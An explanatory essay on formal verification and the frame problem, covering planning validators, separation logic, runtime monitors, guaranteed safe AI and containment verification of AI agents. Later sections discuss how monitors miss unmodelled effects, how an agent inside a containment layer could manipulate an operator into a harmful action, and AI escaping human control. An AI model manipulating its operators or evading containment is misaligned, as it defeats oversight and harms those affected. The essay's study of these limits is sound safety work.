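A validator is a separate program that checks whether a planner's plan solves the problem. Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published the best-known one, VAL, in 2004. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL sometimes accepted plans that don't work. If a problem had objects called OA, OB, O and AOB, VAL treated P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB) as the same fact, apparently because both pairs of names join to form "OAOB". Tests on standard planning problems had not revealed this bug.

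Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a new validator in the proof-checking program Isabelle, and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. It works as follows:

1. Check the problem file, for example that the modeller has declared every predicate.
2. Take the set of atoms that are true at the start as the current state s.
3. Look up the next action in the plan and fill in the objects it applies to.
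4. Check that its precondition is true in s, treating any atom missing from s as false.
5. Replace s with (s \ D) ∪ A, where D is the action's delete list and A its add list.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the plan ends, then check the goal.

The validator checks goals rather than safety specifications, but an engineer can add ¬alarm to the goal and to every precondition. In the reduced model, s is empty at the start because sw1 is open and the alarm is silent. The precondition of closing sw1 is therefore true. The action adds sw1 and deletes nothing, so step 5 gives

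(∅ \ ∅) ∪ {sw1} = {sw1}

The final state contains sw1 and doesn't contain "alarm", so the validator accepts the plan.

In this check, the alarm stays silent after sw1 closes because "alarm" was missing from the old state and step 5 added only sw1. No line states that closing sw1 leaves the alarm unchanged. The inertia premise is in the update function, which takes three lines to define in Isabelle (the equivalent code in VAL takes 75). The one-line proof from a successor state axiom at least contains a sentence about the alarm that an electrician could read and reject. In this check, she would have to notice that an effect is missing from the problem file.

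The update function only defines what "valid" means, so it isn't false. The mistake comes from assuming that the robot's real movement matches the description in the file. Abdulaziz and Lammich state this assumption in a separate theorem, a version of Lifschitz's result about sound STRIPS operators. Their *Semantics of AI Planning Languages* contains the Isabelle code. One condition of the theorem is that the real action leaves every unlisted atom unchanged. Isabelle can't check this, because it depends on the wiring.

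The validator can't derive indirect effects either, because it supports neither PDDL's axioms nor conditional effects. Abdulaziz and Lammich call axioms a logical extension, but report that planning researchers don't agree on their exact meaning. They also didn't verify the parser, which reads the problem file. If a bug in the parser dropped an effect, the result would be the same as if the modeller had forgotten it.

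To prove that *no* plan sets off the alarm, an engineer can make "the alarm is sounding" the goal and ask a planner to show that the problem has no solution. This is risky if the planner is unverified. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) presents a verified translation from planning problems into logical formulas and uses it to test a leading planner that works in a similar way. That planner sometimes wrongly reported that no solution of a given length existed. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses the same kind of claim for planning problems that involve time. Given the reduced model, even a verified program would report that no plan sets off the alarm.

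### Inertia as a theorem about memory

For computer memory, there is a proof that the unaffected parts stay the same. Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed separation logic around 2000 to reason about programs that use pointers. According to *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020), its "frame rule" goes back to the frame problem in AI.

The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when program C starts, C runs without a memory error, and Q is true if it finishes. P ∗ R means that the memory divides into two separate parts, with P true of one and R true of the other. The frame rule is

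from {P} C {Q} infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

as long as C doesn't assign to any variable that R mentions. Suppose C writes the number 2 into the memory cell at address x, and x ↦ 1 means that this cell contains 1. From

{x ↦ 1} C {x ↦ 2}

the rule gives

{x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 1} C {x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 1}

Nobody had to write an axiom saying that C does not change y. Without the ∗, x and y might be two names for the same cell, and writing to x would also change the value at y. Lin wanted his compiler to derive this kind of indirect effect for large C programs.

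The rule is a theorem because of how separation logic defines a memory error. C may use only the cells that P describes and any new ones it allocates. Reading or writing any other cell counts as an error. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose P ∗ R is true. The memory consists of a part h₁, of which P is true, and a separate part h₂, of which R is true.
2. Since {P} C {Q} is true, C would run without an error even if h₁ were the only memory available. It therefore never uses a cell in h₂.
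3. When h₂ is present, C does the same work on h₁ and leaves h₂ unchanged.
4. Q is now true of C's part of the memory and R is still true of h₂, so Q ∗ R is true.

If the programmer forgot that C also writes to y, she couldn't prove {x ↦ 1} C {x ↦ 2}, because C uses a cell that the precondition doesn't mention. In planning, a forgotten effect instead lets the safety proof succeed, because an effect that nobody has listed can't violate the specification.

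In separation logic, inertia is proved from the instructions the computer will execute, and the computer enforces it by changing only the cells those instructions specify. In planning, inertia is assumed. The update function limits an action's effects to its add and delete lists, but when the robot moves a real switch, nothing limits the effects to those lists.

The guarantee for memory depends on physics too. Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in 2014 that repeatedly reading some rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, so a program can change cells it never writes to. Engineers can also enforce inertia outside computers. If an electrician cuts the wire that lets the light trigger the alarm, and no other connection exists, there is a physical reason to believe that closing sw1 leaves the alarm silent.

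*Proof-Carrying Plans* applies a logic of this family to AI planning. Each plan comes with a proof that a small program can check, so the user doesn't have to trust the planner. The logic keeps the frame rule, so a proof about the few fluents that an action mentions also shows that all the others keep their values. For example, from {¬sw1} close-sw1 {sw1}, one can infer that a silent alarm stays silent.

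The enforcement doesn't carry over. *Proof-Carrying Plans* proves its logic sound relative to the meaning of PDDL, which already limits each action to its listed effects. The proof of {¬sw1} close-sw1 {sw1} uses only the action's description, so it would succeed however the switch is wired.

### Where verified software has failed

There is some evidence from software about which parts of a verified system go wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code and ran tests in which, for example, the network duplicated or lost messages. They found 16 bugs:

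| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | a server mistook part of a request for the whole request and crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after the researchers had disabled its protection against duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool could miss a crash of the theorem prover and report that the program had passed |
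| Verified protocols | 0 | none found in more than eight months |

Two of the 11 bugs in the first row closely resemble forgotten ramifications. When Chapar tried to send a message that was too large, a library function failed but left the beginning of the message in an internal buffer. The function could attach this fragment to a later message, and the receiving server could then store data that no client had sent. The other bug was in Verdi, where a function generated from verified code crashed if one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function called itself repeatedly until it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover the use of stack memory.

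The proofs did help where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. But they give a good reason to expect fewer failures in verified parts. A bug in verified code goes unnoticed only if the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake.

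Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. None of the systems was a planner. Still, the bugs they found were in the assumptions behind the proofs, and so is the missing wire in the reduced model. The unverified connecting code was usually only a few hundred lines, and the researchers built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The corresponding part of a robot's plan is whatever connects the robot's movements to the rest of the building, for which nobody has source code.

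### Checking the model while the system runs

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, accept that every model differs from reality and check during operation whether the observations still fit. Their example is a water tank. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the water level x and chooses a flow f, which is negative when water leaves the tank. The level must stay between 0 and a maximum m. In the model, the level changes at the rate f, and the controller may choose any flow with

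−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Even at the highest flow allowed, the tank is only just full by the next measurement, so a theorem prover can show that it never overflows.

This proof doesn't cover a tank with a second hose that nobody put into the model. ModelPlex therefore derives a test, called a monitor, from the model. If x is the previous level, x⁺ the new one, f⁺ the chosen flow and t⁺ the time since the last decision, the monitor checks that

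- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε;
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺;
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε;
- x and x⁺ are not negative.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and now contains 9, and the controller measures the level every two seconds. It chooses an inflow of 0.25 litres per second, so the next reading should be 9.5. If the sensor shows 9.8 because of the forgotten hose, the second condition fails and a backup controller can shut the inflow before the tank overflows. Checking only that the level is below 10 would give no warning until it was too late. (A practical monitor allows some slack for inaccurate sensors.)

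ModelPlex also generates monitors that check the controller's commands before they reach the valves, and others that predict whether the system could become unsafe before the next check. The predictions require a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model, and Mitsch and Platzer note that no guarantee is possible without one.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) combined such monitors with a chain of verified tools that produces the controller's executable program. This addresses the kind of gap that Fonseca and colleagues found between verified models and running software. Safety then depends on whether the model of the physical environment is accurate, and the monitors check this while the system runs.

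The main theorem about ModelPlex guarantees safety if every pair of successive observations passes the monitor and all variables that the model doesn't change stay constant. The second condition is an inertia premise. Mitsch and Platzer then show how to replace part of this premise with a test. An engineer can add any variable she can measure, and the monitor will check that it hasn't changed.

For the reduced model, she could install a microphone and have the monitor check

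alarm⁺ = alarm

This is the frame axiom of 1969, except that a program now checks it against the world after every action. When the robot closes sw1 while sw2 is closed, the check detects the model's error only after the alarm has started. The water tank gives some warning because its level rises gradually, but the alarm starts in a single step. A prediction could prevent this only if the modeller had listed a sudden start of the alarm as a possible deviation.

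A further result lets irrelevant variables change, so the monitor still works if the water gets warmer. To prove it, Mitsch and Platzer construct a second sequence of states that matches the real one on the monitored variables but keeps everything else constant. The monitor uses only the monitored variables, so its output is the same for both.

For the same reason, the monitor can't detect a change in an unmeasured variable unless the change affects a measured one. It detects the forgotten hose because the hose raises the water level. At the pumping station, where an extra pump also waters a greenhouse, the pressure, pump and leak readings are the same whether the plants live or die. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can only partly observe, but the engineer still has to decide which variables belong in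 the model. She would put a moisture sensor in the greenhouse only if she already suspected that the pump watered the plants.

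## 2024 to 2026: guaranteed safe AI and the demand to model every relevant effect

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that advanced AI systems should come with the kind of guarantee that earlier work had sought for plans. Joseph Halpern, who had helped to define when a simpler causal model is accurate, was one of the 17 researchers who wrote it. The paper goes further than most planning research in requiring the world model to cover every effect that matters to the safety specification. The reduced model of the alarm circuit fails that requirement, but its modeller thought it passed, so it is unclear how anyone could tell whether a model covers every relevant effect.

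### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal adds three components to an AI system. A world model predicts the possible effects of the AI's outputs, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks what it does. In one example, an AI screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease.

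Let S be the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Δ(O × S) is the set of probability distributions over the next observation and state, and P means that the model returns a set of such distributions. The set needs only one distribution if the modeller can put a number on her uncertainty, but it can contain several if she can't, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. For closing sw1, the model might return one distribution in which the alarm starts with probability 0.1, or all distributions over "starts" and "stays silent". The highest probability of an alarm in the latter set is 1, so a verifier that considers the worst case rejects the plan.

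The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of AI and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

The reduced model satisfies this formal definition. For closing sw1, it returns "sw1 closed, alarm silent" with certainty, so the probability of an alarm is zero. The formal definition does not require comparing m with the world. That comparison appears only in an informal version, which adds that the world model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate them if feasible. We can call this the coverage criterion.

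### Which effects are relevant?

The coverage criterion requires a model to include only what is relevant to the specification, not the whole world. If the specification is about the alarm, the colour of the switches is irrelevant. At the pumping station, a model without the greenhouse would meet the criterion if the specification limited only leaks, even though the plants would still die. To protect the plants, the specification has to mention them or use a general term such as "harm", which could make almost anything the pump affects relevant.

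Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate. Its specification covers the health of the ecosystem, but the description of its world model mentions only climate dynamics. The sketch is one line long, and a real project would presumably add species and food webs, though an ecologist would still have to choose which ones.

A program can work out which variables already in a model are relevant to the alarm by tracing the rules backwards from it. In the full circuit, it reaches the light and then both switches, so it marks all four fluents as relevant. In the reduced model, the alarm depends only on its own earlier value, so the program marks even sw1 as irrelevant. That is correct for the reduced model, although sw1 does affect the alarm in the building. To find out that sw2 matters, someone has to learn about the wiring.

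The coverage criterion is therefore the same completeness assumption, limited to the fluents in the specification and whatever influences them. Over-approximation doesn't remove that assumption, because the modeller can't prove any plan safe until she states which actions don't affect the alarm.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if somebody built them successfully. The levels differ in how an omitted variable might come to light:

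| Level | World model | What happens to an omitted variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the AI's design | there is no list of variables to compare with the world |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | nobody can easily tell whether the network represents it |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they have written | a test can reveal the gap if a human-written model contains the variable |
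| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | an expert may notice the gap |
| 4 | models proven to be sound abstractions of physical laws | the proof accounts for it if the physical description includes it |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | it can't invalidate the proof |

A Level 1 simulator can predict everything its training rewarded and still lack a variable that safety depends on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish a model sufficient for a task from one sufficient for safety. Their survey describes MuZero, a program that learns an internal model for planning without having to reconstruct what it observes. If a robot earned rewards only for closing sw1, such a model could predict its rewards perfectly without representing the alarm at all.

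At Level 2, the guarantee can take several models into account, which is an advantage over relying on one. Suppose the generator gives a weight of 0.1 to models with a wire from sw1 to the alarm, and sw2 is closed with probability 0.5 in those models. The estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so an engineer with a limit of 0.01 would reject the plan, even though most of the models have no wire. But if no generated model contains the wire, its probability is zero, and Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero.

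Level 4 doesn't solve the problem, because the laws of physics don't determine which wires a building has, even though they apply to wires the modeller hasn't thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, which says that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Modellers have to learn such facts by observation, just as they have to observe that there is a second switch.

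Level 5 requires no facts about the building, but almost nothing about the building can be proved at that level, because a proof must hold in every possible world. In one possible world a wire runs from sw1 to the alarm, and in another the alarm starts by itself. A verifier could still prove properties of the AI's own outputs, such as that the robot never sends the command to close sw1.

An engineer can mix levels, for example using a Level 5 model for sensors and a weaker model for social effects. Any guarantee that involves people then depends on the weaker model.

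### People who might do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. Such a model would itself amount to a very capable AI. They suggest instead a nondeterministic world model that gives a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier then has to check the specification for every behaviour in the set.

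Suppose someone in the other room sometimes closes sw2. If records show sw2 closed on one day in ten, a probabilistic model might give the plan a risk of 0.1. That figure would be wrong if the person changed her habits after the robot arrived. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar worry about test drives of autonomous vehicles, since human drivers may become more aggressive around the vehicles as they get used to them. A nondeterministic model allows sw2 to be open or closed, so the verifier rejects the plan however often she closes it.

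The set of behaviours must exclude some actions, because a person who might do anything might set off the alarm by hand. The modeller therefore has to decide what people can't or won't do, and this decision works like a frame axiom about them. The set is also limited to behaviour that can be described using the states S, so it can include closing sw2 only if S has a variable for that switch.

### Does a world model make inertia explicit?

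Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One of their answers is that a verifier can account for uncertainty about the model. Another is that an AI system would pose a serious danger of escaping human control only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and if that is possible, sufficiently accurate world models are possible too.

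This second answer is more convincing for deliberate takeovers than for side effects. An AI that carries out a complicated plan has to predict the effects its plan relies on, but it can be ignorant of the others. For example, the controller at the pumping station always keeps the pump off, and would kill the plants without representing them.

They also reply that every AI safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a fair defence against critics who prefer testing, because testers also assume that their tests omit nothing important, and they usually have no document that an outsider could check for omissions. Regulators could examine a world model and dispute its premises, as they can in other industries where developers must state the assumptions behind a risk assessment.

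Whether inertia is explicit in a model depends on how the model is written. McCarthy and Hayes would have written a sentence saying that toggling sw1 leaves the alarm unchanged. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend probabilistic programs as one format for world models. In a program, a variable keeps its value unless some line assigns it a new one, so the same claim is expressed only by the absence of a line that changes the alarm when sw1 is toggled.

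A tool could help people find omitted effects by listing, for each variable in the specification, the actions that can never change it in the model, directly or indirectly. For the reduced model it would print "toggling sw1 never starts the alarm", and an electrician could object. With 50 actions and one alarm, the list would have at most 50 entries, whereas a model with those actions and 100 fluents could need 4,900 frame axioms. The restriction to relevant effects therefore makes an audit much more practical. The tool still couldn't reveal a missing effect on the greenhouse if the model had no variable for it.

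### The error bound

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how doubt about the model could enter a guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that an AI system satisfies its specification for n steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it was right at the first step, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on, which gives the product. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the result is about 0.37:

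| ε | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.00001 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.90 |

These are lower limits. A wrong prediction need not cause any harm, so the real chance of safety could be much higher than 0.37.

The multiplication is valid only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. The errors don't have to be independent. But if ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps could all occur in different runs, so the guaranteed probability of an error-free run is 1 − nε, which is zero for ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000.

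The proof can't establish ε, because every step takes the model as given. One way to estimate ε is to compare the model's predictions with observations. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.001, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error, and about 300,000 for 0.00001. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the AI will operate. For instance, the reduced model would pass any number of trials with sw2 open. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise empirical testing because it depends on this resemblance, but estimating ε from trials depends on it too.

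The choice of plan can also raise ε. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A planner that must avoid the alarm will choose to close sw1 in the reduced model, because the model is wrong about that action. An error rate measured on randomly chosen actions may therefore be much lower than the rate on the actions a planner picks.

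Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and then verifying it again, which reduces n. For ten steps, the limit is 0.990. Over a hundred such periods, the limit still falls to 0.37, so shorter periods help only if people use what they learn in each one to correct the model, or stop when observations no longer fit it.

### Critics and replies

Some critics think that accurate world models are unattainable for most problems that matter. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology don't provide complete sets of rules that a theorem prover could use, and that even with such rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions precisely enough. The alarm circuit supports the point about measurement. Its rules fit in two lines, but the proof still fails because of the position of one switch.

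Supporters concede many of the practical difficulties, including that few engineers use formal methods today, but they answer that AI is becoming much better at mathematics, which should make proofs easier, and that society will face more powerful adversaries. Easier proofs would help where proving is the hard part. In the alarm example, the proof already takes one line, and making it easier would not reveal that the wire exists.

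Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that there are fundamental limits on specifying correct behaviour. One argument is that when a system checks the meaning of its own outputs, even simplified versions of the task are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. This problem is separate from relevance, because a verifier with unlimited computing power would still accept the reduced model.

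Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is a friendlier critic in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues also favour a portfolio, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Deeper theory later helped engineers reduce the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade, so models can evidently make things much safer without being complete.

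They also list modest goals that need little modelling of the outside world, such as building a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. These specifications concern what the device itself does. The most direct attempt to apply this idea to AI agents came in 2026.

### Proofs at the boundary

An AI agent usually acts through ordinary software that reads its output and opens a file or calls a tool. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of that software without assuming anything about the AI's intentions. They model the AI as able to return any value of a fixed type called Action. The software, called the containment layer, either turns each action into a "boundary event", such as reading a particular file, or rejects it. A policy specifies which events are allowed, given the action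 and the states before and after it.

The guarantee uses the simulation argument for abstractions. Moon and Varshney prove that an abstract model of the layer obeys the policy for every sequence of actions, and that the layer's detailed model matches the abstract model step by step. The detailed model therefore obeys the policy whatever the AI does. They apply the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. Their policy allows an agent to read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. The proof-checking program Dafny verified each path through the layer in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

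This result applies to a real agent only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the layer and appears in the model as a boundary event. Moon and Varshney call this premise effect exclusivity. It has the same form as the completeness assumption, but engineers can do more to make it true. They can remove the agent's network access and run it inside a sandbox that restricts what it can reach. The premise can still fail because of operating system bugs or hardware faults. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

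Effect exclusivity covers effects up to the boundary. What a permitted action does afterwards is another matter. Suppose the robot in the alarm circuit acts through such a layer, with sw2 closed at the start:

| Policy | Can the layer enforce it? | Does the robot set off the alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot may toggle sw1 | yes | yes, if it toggles sw1 |
| The robot may toggle sw1 only when a sensor shows that sw2 is open | yes, if the sensor's readings reach the layer | no, if the sensor is accurate |
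| The robot may never toggle sw1 | yes | no, but it can't reach its goal |

The proof is equally sound in all three cases. But whoever writes the policy has to know about the wire to choose one that keeps the alarm silent and still lets the robot do its job. Boundary verification therefore removes the need to predict what the AI will do, but the policy writer must still predict the consequences of each permitted action. Moon and Varshney add that a layer offering a general-purpose command line gives a weak guarantee, because that one action can do almost anything.

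The method also doesn't cover truthfulness, non-deception or non-manipulation, because the policy can't refer to the meaning of what the AI writes. An agent that is allowed to send messages could persuade the operator to close sw1 by hand. The message would comply with the policy, but it would indirectly set off the alarm through the operator's action.

One of Moon and Varshney's experiments reproduced the mistake in the reduced model. Language models wrote the formal specifications from a template with fields for recording an agent's effects, but the template had no field for what one of the agents actually did. A language model that had access to that agent's code left the nearest field empty, so the requirement that every recorded effect be permitted was true only because no effects were recorded. The specification passed three quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

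Moon and Varshney propose another check, that each field in a safety requirement can be filled in some reachable state. A similar check on the circuit would have shown that no action in the reduced model can ever start the alarm, which is suspicious in a model built to study the alarm. If the model also had a test button, the alarm could start in some states, and the check would not reveal the missing wire.

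### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA originally wanted to combine scientific world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for the programme's applications.

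The plan has changed a good deal since then. Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

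ARIA's programme now prioritises cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In the *Safeguarded AI* funding call, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". In such projects, much of the world model describes the hardware, the surrounding software and what an attacker can do, so leaving out a possible attack is the same kind of omission as the missing wire.

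ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, so it isn't evidence that broader world models are impossible. But it means the programme's main demonstrations will be of little help in judging whether anyone can list the relevant effects in a hospital or an ecosystem.

The theory teams have kept the wider ambition. Their goal, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes it, is a language in which people can "formally model and soundly over approximate" many kinds of system. Ammann wants it to be able to represent systems such as power grids, water treatment, robots that work around people, epidemics and clinical trials, though her list doesn't imply that finished models exist. ARIA is also letting earlier projects run to completion. In one of them, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical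 models of its processes. Interviews are a sensible way to look for omitted effects, since the people who work with a system are the most likely to know what else an action affects.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. For fields such as climate science and macroeconomics, where the causal structure is uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could catch two parts of a climate model that contradict each other, but not an effect missing from both.
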